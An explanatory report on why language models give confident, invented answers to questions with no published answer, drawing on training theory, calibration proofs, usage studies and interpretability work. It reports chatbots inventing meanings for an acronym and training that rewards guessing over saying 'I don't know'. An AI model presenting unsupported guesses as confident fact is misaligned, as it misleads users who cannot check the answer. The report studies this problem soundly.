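# Why questions that experts leave unanswered invite confident confabulation by language models

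## What is an unanswered question, and what is confabulation?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. An unanswered question is one that has no answer in any authoritative source, such as a textbook, a journal or an official notice, whatever the reason. Perhaps nobody has looked into it, or the people who know aren't allowed to say. The worry is that people turn to a chatbot most readily when experts have nothing to offer, and that the chatbot then replies as confidently as it would about the boiling point of water. This is a hypothesis, and parts of it could be wrong while others hold.

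### How a language model learns to answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. Most of the computing goes into pretraining, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the model learns to predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, and after enough rounds the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". The model also learns how people write when they answer a question, and it can use that style even when it hasn't learned the facts.

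A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not behave like an assistant until post-training, when developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Sometimes a person judges the outputs. For example, a rater reads two draft condolence letters and picks the better one, and the model becomes more likely to write letters like it. Sometimes a program judges them, by checking whether the model got 391 for 17 times 23. An unanswered question is hard to judge either way, because the rater cannot look up the answer and the program has no answer key, though developers can still reward a model for declining to guess. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, but this helps only if there is something to find.

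Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes anything from "I don't know" to a partial answer with a note about what is missing. In its example, a dog's owner reports a prescription of 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The right response is to ask how much the dog weighs.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it rains about 80% of the time. Similarly, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. Confidence here means stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model reports or that researchers read from its outputs. A calibrated model need not abstain. It can answer every question, as long as it attaches a low probability, such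 as 10%, to its wildest guesses. It can also be calibrated on average but badly overconfident on one kind of question. But chatbots seldom give a probability with their replies, so most readers can judge confidence only by tone.

### Three chatbots and an acronym

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" listed on the New York Stock Exchange, although the fund's initials do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the replies included "I don't know" or a question about where the user had seen the letters.

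PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues developed to map the variation among many genomes at once (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024). The case clearly shows what a model's guessing looks like, but it cannot show that models guess because experts have left a question unanswered, since this question had a published answer in a specialized area of genomics.

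In this report, a confabulation is a specific, plausible answer that a person or a model gives without the knowledge to support it and without intending to deceive. The word comes from neurology and psychiatry. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient covers a gap in memory with real memories from another time. Later researchers called a similar kind "provoked" because a question brings it on.

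*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes such a patient, Henry, who has frontal brain damage. Henry correctly says that he has a wife and four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he could have had four children in four months, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. Healthy people do something similar. In an experiment that Bortolotti discusses, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, then said they had chosen it for its softness or colour.

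Henry is not lying, because a liar knows the story is false. Bortolotti prefers definitions of confabulation based on missing evidence rather than falsehood, since a person without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. In a definition by Coltheart and Turner that Bortolotti quotes, a person who doesn't know the answer to a question responds by "offering an answer to it rather than saying 'I don't know'". If we apply this to models, a lucky guess is also a confabulation. A chatbot with no information about a stranger's birthday confabulates when it names a date, even if the date is correct.

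### Why not just say "hallucination"?

Most people who write about language models call the models' false statements hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods in general. In medicine, a hallucination is a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made an early call for more care with the metaphor in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. In a psychiatric comparison, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue firmly for "confabulation", because a chatbot that invents a reference has perceived nothing. They also distinguish confabulation from being misinformed, as when a model repeats an error from its training data, and this distinction matters for measurement.

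Definitions of confabulation still vary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, applies the word to all confidently presented false content, which covers everything others call hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it much more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib names the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. The narrower definition is useful because researchers can test for arbitrariness by asking again, but it excludes unsupported guesses that are the same every time or happen to be right. This report uses a sense closer to the one in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li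 and Du, 2026), where a model confabulates when it answers without the knowledge to back the answer up.

Some object to both words. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* argues that "confabulation" presumes an agent with some attitude to the truth, whereas a model only generates sequences of signs. That objection is reasonable if the word is meant to explain anything. De Boer and colleagues concede most of it. They hold that models resemble confabulating patients in behaviour, because both fill gaps with something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* adds that clinical confabulation involves a "great feeling of rightness" and a stubborn resistance to correction. The definition above does not require a model to have that feeling, and whether its stated confidence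 is equally high has to be measured.

### Seven reasons for having no answer

Questions go unanswered for different reasons, and a good reply depends on the reason. A flat "I don't know" leaves the reason out, which is the complaint in the title of *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024). The table gives an everyday example of each kind of unanswered question, what a good reply would include, and a guess at what a model's training text would have contained.

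| Why there is no answer | Example | A good reply | What the training text probably holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have said that nobody knows | Is there intelligent life elsewhere in the universe? | Nobody knows; this is how astronomers are looking. | Many statements that nobody knows |
| Nobody has studied it | Does this herbal tea clash with my new migraine tablet? | No known study covers the two together; a pharmacist can judge from the ingredients. | Articles on the tea, articles on the tablet |
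| It is too local or personal | Why did the bakery on our corner close? | There is no record to go on; the neighbours may know. | Reasons why bakeries close |
| It is too recent | What caused yesterday's train crash? | Investigators have not reported yet, and early accounts often change. | Reports on earlier crashes |
| Law or ethics keeps it private | How much did the hospital pay that family to settle? | The terms are confidential, and any figure would be a guess. | Sums from other settlements |
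| Experts disagree | At what age should a child get a smartphone? | Specialists differ; these are the main positions and the reasons for them. | Several answers, many of them confident |
| The premise is false | How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark? | None, because the Ark was Noah's. | The answer to a nearly identical question |

De Boer and colleagues use the Moses question to show that people and models alike may answer "two" without noticing that Moses has been substituted for Noah. The kinds of unanswered questions overlap. Yesterday's crash may be both recent and only local news, and a drug may have no trial in pregnant women because a trial would be unethical, so there is no result to withhold. Somebody does know the answer to some unanswered questions, as the baker knows why the bakery closed, and then the most useful part of the reply is often whom to ask.

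Researchers have sorted unanswerable questions in different ways. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, collected 3,437 of them in six categories: the future, unsolved problems, controversies, false assumptions, counterfactuals, and questions too vague to answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) sorts a sample of 100 into five categories, including "no scientific consensus" and "completely subjective". Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six situations in which a model should abstain, including questions about events too recent for its training data. None of the three schemes has a separate category for the tea, the bakery or the settlement.

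The way Amayuelas and colleagues gathered their questions suggests why. They asked online workers to write a question and explain why its answer remains unknown. Somebody who can do that already knows that the answer is unknown, usually because an expert has said so publicly. The question about the herbal tea would not have been collected, because the person who wonders about the tea doesn't know that nobody has tested it.

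### What silence leaves behind

A declared unknown is a question whose answer experts have said in print is not known. A silent question is one that authoritative sources don't address at all, even to say that the answer is unknown. Physicists have often written that nobody can tell what came before the Big Bang. A model that learned to predict their writing has learned to follow the question with "nobody knows", so it abstains by imitating the text. For the questions about the tea and the tablet, there is no such sentence to imitate. The nearest text is about other teas and other tablets, and most of the people who wrote it had an answer.

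If that reasoning is right, models should do well on declared unknowns, and there is some evidence that they do. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always abstained on Known Unknowns, a small set of questions, and almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Newer models have long since replaced these. The contrast is also not the most relevant one here, because a question can call for abstention simply because the asker left out a detail, as with the unweighed dog, and not because experts have left it unanswered.

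Training a model to recognise some kinds of unknown question may help it recognise others. Amayuelas and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 models on their own collection of questions, and most of the models then got better at recognising unknown questions in a second collection they hadn't trained on. The second collection has categories for "no scientific consensus" and "completely subjective", but none for questions that experts have passed over, so we can't tell from this result whether the improvement would extend to those.

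### The claim in four parts

The worry at the start bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. People bring models unanswered questions more often than the standard tests contain them.
2. Models err more on unanswered questions than on others.
3. Their stated confidence does not fall enough to match.
4. The people who ask cannot check the answer.

The gap between the questions on a test and the questions people choose to ask is a selection effect, and it could be small. If people mostly want help with emails, code and dinner, a model might be very bad at questions that experts leave unanswered and still do little harm by answering them.

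"Err" needs a careful definition when there is no known answer to compare with. A figure for the secret settlement is right or wrong, even if only the lawyers can tell. But asserting a firm "yes" on whether intelligent life exists elsewhere is a mistake even if it turns out to be true, because nothing supports it. On questions like this, a model errs when it gives a definite answer but should have abstained.

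The PGGB case suggests another explanation for any excess of errors on questions that experts have left unanswered. Models may guess about whatever rarely appears in their training text, whether or not an expert has published the answer. Unanswered questions would then be just the extreme case of obscure ones, and a fair test would compare them with questions whose answers are documented but obscure, rather than with questions about well-known facts such as the capital of France.

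High error rates would also matter less if models sounded less confident when they were less accurate, because readers who are told an answer is a guess can treat it as one. According to NIST, the danger is that people believe false content, often because the system presents it confidently, and then act on it. Anyone who doubted "Perfect Guard Group Buy" could have checked it by finding the genomics paper. But someone who looks for a source to check a chatbot's answer about the tea and the tablet may run into a data void, a topic with little or no reliable material online, and so find nothing that contradicts the chatbot.

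## Do people bring models the questions that experts leave unanswered?

Before chatbots, people whose web searches failed could turn to Yahoo! Answers, where anyone could post a question and volunteers would reply. In *When web search fails, searchers become askers*, Liu, Agichtein and colleagues (2012) followed people from the search engine to the forum. Their work is the nearest precedent for the idea that people save unanswered questions for chatbots, since a forum also accepts questions that no web page has answered.

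Liu (2014), in *Improving Usefulness of Community Question Answering Services*, describes the data more fully. Liu matched a sample of Yahoo's search logs for June 2011 with the questions the same people posted on Yahoo! Answers. A search session ended after 30 minutes without activity. A session counted as a move to the forum if the person posted exactly one question and it shared at least one meaningful word with an earlier search. Liu left out anyone who had never posted on Yahoo! Answers, because they might not have known where to ask. Of 1,287,238 sessions, 21,231 (1.65%) led to a question.

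The people who went on to ask a question had searched harder than most. They typed an average of 3.8 different queries per session, against 2.5 in sessions that didn't lead to a question, and their queries were nearly twice as long. More than 90% of their queries were unique in the month's log, while about a fifth of the queries in the other sessions each appeared in more than 100 sessions.

But a rare question may still have an easy answer. One of Liu's searchers wanted to know what to serve with chicken salad, and another what it costs to fix the air conditioning in a PT Cruiser. A third typed "solve n^2-2n-3=5000" and then posted the homework problem behind it, which asked how many key rings a company sells on a day when it makes $5,000, if selling n thousand earns a profit of n² − 2n − 3 thousand dollars. The searcher should have written 5 instead of 5000, because the formula gives the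 profit in thousands. That gives n = 4, or 4,000 key rings. Probably no web page had that answer, but any algebra teacher could have worked it out.

Liu suggests that a search might fail because the need is hard to express in a short query, the web has nothing relevant, or the person prefers to deal with a human. Only the lack of relevant pages would point to an unanswered question, and nobody can tell from the logs how often that was the reason. In nearly half of the sessions that led to a question, the person clicked on an existing Yahoo! Answers page right before asking. Some may have found a similar question there with a poor answer, and others may have used the link only to get to the site.

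When a chatbot fails to answer a hard question, it is easy to assume that experts haven't answered it either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a plan to build a set of difficult questions from Search Arena, where people compare the answers of two models that can search the web. The set would have used questions on which people had marked both answers as bad, but the plan failed because newer models answered most of them correctly.

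### Do people search first and chat second?

If chatbots have taken over the role of Yahoo! Answers, people should often search the web first and turn to the chatbot afterwards. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) examined this order using data from people in the United States and Great Britain who had agreed to let software record their browsing. They put each person's searches, page visits and chatbot messages from February 2026 on one timeline and split it into sessions wherever nothing happened for 30 minutes. Weighting each person equally, 18.3% of the sessions that included a chatbot had web activity only before the chat, and 10.5% had it only after. The results for March were very similar.

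Iannelli and Ai then compared how the same people used chatbots and search engines. In chatbot sessions, page visits were 7.0 percentage points more common before the first message than after the last one. With ordinary searches, they were 13.5 points less common before the search than after it. The paper's main result is the gap between these two differences, 20.6 points after rounding.

About two thirds of that difference comes from the search engines, which exist to send people to other pages. The part from chatbots is smaller and varies by chatbot and country. It was 9.1 points for ChatGPT but 1.2 for Gemini, and 10.3 points in Great Britain but 1.9 in the United States.

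The order of events also doesn't show that a search failed, and Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that it doesn't prove anything about cause. They had no text from the searches or the chats, and they counted a visit to any other page as web activity. That activity could be a long article that someone then asked ChatGPT to summarise, or football scores that someone checked before asking for a recipe. A search came before the first message in only 33.8% of sessions, so about two thirds had no recent search that could have failed. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a marketing-technology company, and they withhold the size of the panel as commercially sensitive. They also couldn't see the use of chatbot apps on phones.

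A travel company's data lean slightly the other way. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot in the app of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. They grouped each customer's activity into journeys, which typically lasted hours and could run for days, and noted when the chats occurred relative to hotel searches. The two studies sort their data into the same four patterns.

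| Where the other activity fell | Iannelli and Ai: web activity around a general chatbot | Yan and colleagues: hotel searches around a travel chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Only before the chat | 18.3% | 12% |
| Only after the chat | 10.5% | 15% |
| On both sides or in between | 37.1% | 31% |
| None | 34.1% | 42% |

Neither study is a clean test. A customer who asks Ctrip's chatbot about temples in Kyoto has no reason to search for a hotel first, and questions about attractions made up 42% of the requests. Still, in journeys that included both chats and hotel searches, customers most often went back and forth between the two, so they don't seem to have kept the chatbot for questions that the search box couldn't handle.

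Data from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help each other, give a hint about which questions people stop posting to forums when they can ask a model. *ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) counts the questions posted there in the five months before and the five months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The total fell from 674,425 to 578,115. Almost all of the drop was in questions that received an answer, which fell from 424,808 to 329,412. Unanswered questions barely fell, from 249,617 to 248,703, so their share rose from 37% to 43%.

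One explanation is that programmers took their easier questions to ChatGPT and kept posting the ones it couldn't solve, which would be the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. But volunteers were also leaving. The number of answers fell by 22%, faster than the number of questions, and that alone could have left more posts unanswered. An unanswered post may also concern something the software's manual explains.

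### What people ask for

People use chatbots for much besides getting answers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT up to July 2025. Nearly 80% fell under writing, practical guidance or seeking information. Writing includes editing and translating the user's own text, which doesn't require an expert to supply a missing fact. Practical guidance includes tutoring, which made up about a tenth of messages and mostly covers things that textbooks explain. The other requests for guidance and information could still include questions that experts haven't answered, but these categories sort messages by topic and don't show whether an answer exists.

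In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 234,839 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 and trained a program to judge whether a search engine could plausibly have handled what the user typed. It classed 79% of the inputs as non-searchable. Most of these were requests for things like images, fiction, role-play and editing, so the figure doesn't show how often people ask questions that experts leave unanswered. The program also counted an input as searchable only with at least 90% confidence, which pushes doubtful cases into the non-searchable group. The topics that leaned towards searchable included advice and specific information, where people do want an answer.

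In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trained programs to classify more than 1.8 million prompts from four collections. In about 40% of the prompts, the user was seeking information. About 60% of those were "analytical", meaning the user wanted a comparison, a prediction, advice or some other judgement. The rest were "factoid" questions, which a single verifiable source can settle.

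Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about 24% of prompts are analytical questions, but that is not the share of unanswered questions. Ceron and colleagues sorted questions by the kind of reply they need, not by whether an expert has published one. People have written whole books about some analytical questions, such as "What are the pros and cons of living in France?", and there may be no source for a factual question such as why the bakery on the corner closed.

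The collections are also biased in different ways. Information seeking was most common, at 74%, in a set of prompts that people had selected and donated. In WildChat, which comes from a free public version of ChatGPT, writing and similar tasks made up 56%. Yu and colleagues drew their conversations from a later release of WildChat, so the two papers are not fully independent.

There is some evidence that chatbots change the questions people ask. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT to learn about a topic in their own time with people who used Google. ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow or specific question in 32 of 98 entries, compared with 5 of 140 for Google users. ChatGPT users also added personal details to get tailored replies, and one was pleased that ChatGPT remembered the previous day's information and "gave me a personalized guide". The numbers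 come from what participants chose to mention, and the paper warns against treating them as measurements.

If the pattern holds, people could ask unanswered questions without meaning to. Someone who would type "beginner strength training" into Google might tell ChatGPT about a bad knee, a new blood pressure tablet and a pair of 8-kilogram dumbbells. Plenty of sources cover beginner strength training, but probably nobody has studied that combination. Liu found a similar change when Yahoo users went from searching to posting questions. Their questions were on average 66 words longer than the searches behind them, and much of the extra text described their own situation. One user had searched for how many bottles to buy for a newborn. Her forum question added that she was nine months pregnant, planned to try breastfeeding, and wanted to know about sizes and brands. Each detail makes it less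 likely that a published answer fits exactly, though an experienced midwife could still give a good answer.

### No expert at hand

People also turn to chatbots when they can't reach a professional. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing became more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed. Emotional wellbeing accounted for about 3.4% of health conversations during the day, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% overnight, according to Mexico Business News' *Mobile Users Bet on AI for Personal Health Queries*.

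The closed surgeries are only one possible reason. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that people's moods tend to worsen during the day, and that people have more time to think about themselves in the evening.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Those hours cover only nine of the day's 24, so if people asked at a steady rate, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside them, or 73% if clinics also close at weekends. A steady rate is an imperfect comparison because people sleep for part of that time. It would be more useful to compare health conversations with ChatGPT conversations about other topics, such as cooking. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital.

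All of this concerns people with no expert at hand, which is different from asking a question no expert has answered. A parent who asks at 3am whether a baby's fever is dangerous is asking a question paediatricians answer every day. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a woman in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost some of her vision. The family had no doctor to ask and blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother's blood pressure turned out to be high, and she went to hospital. Doctors have long known that sudden loss of vision is an emergency.

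Some health questions fall into real gaps in the literature. Medication safety, side effects and interactions made up 6.8% of the conversations about symptoms in the Copilot data, a category that would include the question about the herbal tea and the migraine tablet. The drug's leaflet probably answers most questions of this kind. Costa-Gomes and colleagues worked from automatic summaries of the conversations, sorted by theme, so their data cannot show how many of these questions the leaflet would have answered.

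The clearest unanswered question among OpenAI's examples came from a specialist. Oral Alpan, an immunologist, had a patient with a rare food allergy who had reacted badly to traces of wheat for about twenty years. After the patient started taking dupilumab for eczema, the reactions stopped. Alpan's team found seven more patients whose food allergies had improved on the drug. Before the research came out, he and a colleague gave GPT-5 Pro an anonymised description of a case to see what it would suggest, and it ranked dupilumab first. OpenAI naturally picked a case that went well. Alpan also already had the evidence to judge the reply, which a patient asking the same question would not have.

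There is much less evidence for law. Ceron and colleagues put legal questions at around 2.3% of information seeking, compared with 9.1% for health. Visa documents, contracts and insurance claims are among the main legal themes. It is rarely clear from the prompts whether the person has a lawyer. And when a tenant who can't afford one asks how long a landlord may keep the deposit, the problem is access to an answer that a statute or an official guide often already gives.

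### How many of the questions could be unanswered?

These studies didn't measure what share of prompts ask unanswered questions, and no other published study appears to have done so directly. The usage data give only a rough upper limit. Requests to write, edit or code aren't questions of this kind, which leaves the roughly 40% of prompts that seek information. If people mainly ask about homework, recipes and common illnesses, most of those prompts must have published answers too. The evidence is consistent with a share of a few percent or of less than 1%.

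Even if only a small share of the questions people bring to models are ones that experts leave unanswered, that would be a lot of questions. OpenAI puts the number of health messages alone at billions a week, and 1% of those would be tens of millions.

A small share of silent questions would also be enough to make people's questions differ from those on the standard tests. A test usually needs an answer key, so its builders leave out questions with no known answer. The exceptions, such as the collection by Amayuelas and colleagues, consist largely of declared unknowns. Silent questions are missing from both kinds of test. The first of the four claims is therefore very likely true in its modest form, that people ask more silent questions than the tests contain. There is little support for the stronger claim that people choose chatbots because experts have said nothing.

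To find out, specialists could take a random sample of information-seeking prompts to chatbots, look for a published answer to each, and record how often they found none. They would have to do the same for Google or Bing searches from the same months to see whether people bring more of these questions to chatbots than to search engines. Yu and colleagues note that no public dataset allows a direct comparison of the two over the same period.

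## Why does a model answer when its training text contains no answer?

Kalai and colleagues, who asked the three chatbots about PGGB, also have a theory of why chatbots guess. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text plausibly, even when it lacks the fact it needs. Post-training could teach it to stop, but developers compare models mainly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues support the claim about pretraining with a proof, but their claim about post-training is an argument about incentives and needs evidence from actual training runs.

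### Writing true text and recognising it

The proof links two tasks. In the writing task, the model produces a text, which is either valid or an error. In the recognition task, it sorts valid texts from errors. Half of these texts come from the training data, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and half are picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues count the model as judging a text valid if that probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors.

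A model that does badly at recognition must also write errors. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the cutoff, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true text, it gives that text too little probability, and the rest has to go to other texts, most of which are wrong. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the main theorem:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognition − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

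The ratio of valid texts to errors is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and how often those texts occur. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down, and training would normally find such an easy improvement.

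If a model must name a stranger's birthday that appears nowhere in its training text, it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability, about 0.274%. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, or about 0.275%. Every date's probability is just below that, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the recognition task, so the error rate there is 50%. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1/364 gives 99.7%, with δ equal to zero because the model accepts nothing. A model guessing at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time, or 364 times out of 365.

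### Facts that appear only once

In that example we know which fact is missing. Nobody can list everything a real training set lacks, but we can approximate how much it lacks with the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 8 of them were the only one of their species on the list. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next bird has an 8% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because 8 of the 100 birds belong to a species not found among the other 99, and the next bird should be much like the recorded ones.

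*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this idea to the facts in a model's training text. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover questions and replies such as "I don't know". They showed that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training.

Suppose the training text states people's birthdays a billion times, and 20% of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we draw another birthday question from the same mix, there is about a 20% chance that the training text never gave the answer. The model can then only guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it gets about 20% of all birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts δ and some small corrections, which total about one percentage point here. With a million statements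 instead of a billion, the corrections would be about 12 points, making the guarantee much weaker.

The number of birthdays mentioned only once matters because it can be used to estimate how many birthdays are missing altogether. The model need not get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since it could memorise all of them. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model that memorised everything it saw would be wrong about 20% of the time, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

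The 20% applies only if people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Einstein's birthday appears often, while a great-uncle's may appear only in an obituary. If people mostly ask chatbots about people who are rarely mentioned, the error rate will be higher.

Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments largely support the link between facts seen once in training, calibration and hallucination. They cite *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025). Miao and Kearns also deliberately made a model less calibrated, so that it put more probability on the facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less.

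### What this implies for silent questions

Silent questions add nothing to the theorem's bound, even though their answers appear zero times. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues use the chance that the next example asks a question the training set hasn't answered and also supplies an answer. If no text ever answers a question, that chance is zero.

When the unknown is declared, a model that copies writers who say "nobody knows" makes no error. For a silent question, the model can draw only on text about similar questions. If most articles about taking a herbal tea with a medicine say whether the combination is safe, a model that predicts text well should predict a verdict on an untested combination too. This inference goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues prove, and the hypothesis about silent questions depends on it more than on any other step.

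The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts, which have no pattern. Kalai and Vempala distinguish these from systematic facts, which follow from rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) illustrates the difference with the novel *The Shining*. No rule implies that it came out in 1977, so a model has to learn the date from text. The sum in a secret settlement is also arbitrary, but a pharmacist can work out much of a tea's effect on a tablet from the ingredients, and perhaps a model can too.

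Models can also make errors about facts that are in their training text. They are known to invent references, for example, even though most books and articles are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem also allows a model that replies "I don't know" to everything. That model never makes an error, and it satisfies the theorem by being badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved chatbot to be poorly calibrated in this technical sense, because post-training should move it away from imitating text and towards abstaining. The theorem explains where the guesses come from, but not why a finished chatbot still makes them.

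### A guess scores better than a blank

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best reply, however unsure the model is.

They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

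| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher when only right answers count, although it makes more than three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little.

This shows only what developers measure. *KARL* (2026) has more direct evidence of what training does to a model. Its pilot study trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The models became more accurate, even on tests unlike the training questions, but they completely stopped abstaining and produced many false answers. The training method compares several replies to the same question and makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If seven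 replies are "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, the method reinforces the guess.

Still, developers can resist these incentives. OpenAI faced the same leaderboards as other developers when it released GPT-5-mini, yet that model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions. Developers can also reward abstention directly. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes a scheme for maths problems in which a model earns a point on an unsolvable problem only by replying "I don't know". *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions was straightforward and did not harm its other abilities.

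But someone has to label the unanswerable questions first. Deleting a number from a maths problem is an easy way to make one that has no solution. To label the question about the tea and the tablet, however, someone would have to search the literature and find nothing, and few people would think of doing that for a training set. So the way a model responds to questions the literature doesn't answer probably carries over from its training on other questions, most of which had answers.

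There is only thin evidence for a common and plausible addition to this account, that models learn to sound sure because human raters prefer confident replies. The closest evidence in Kalai and colleagues' review is WildBench, which uses a language model to score replies to real users out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, which is probably where "I don't know" would land. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. But these scores follow rules written by one test's designers, so they don't measure what people prefer.

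Training also puts some pressure on models not to guess. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A rater who follows that ranking will penalize any error they notice. But errors are hard to notice when experts haven't answered the question, so the rater may well judge the reply by how complete and confident it sounds.

### A circuit for "I can't answer"

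Researchers have also looked inside models to find what makes them answer or decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated its workings with millions of "features", each active on a particular kind of text, such as text about Texas. They traced which features switch others on or off, then changed some of them in the real model to see whether its replies changed as predicted.

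Lindsey and colleagues tested the language model Haiku on Michael Batkin, a name it had no information on. Without the chat format, as a plain text predictor, Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As a chatbot, it replied with an apology that it had no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, these features were suppressed by others that respond to familiar names and known answers, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially switched on the familiar-name and known-answer features for Batkin, the model answered with a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

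The same thing can happen without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, with no intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, who is less famous than Karpathy. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes errors like the Karpathy one as misfires, in which the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person.

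Lindsey and colleagues say that these case studies are successes, and that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They seem to have found only part of the mechanism, because they had to change the features far more than the features vary naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

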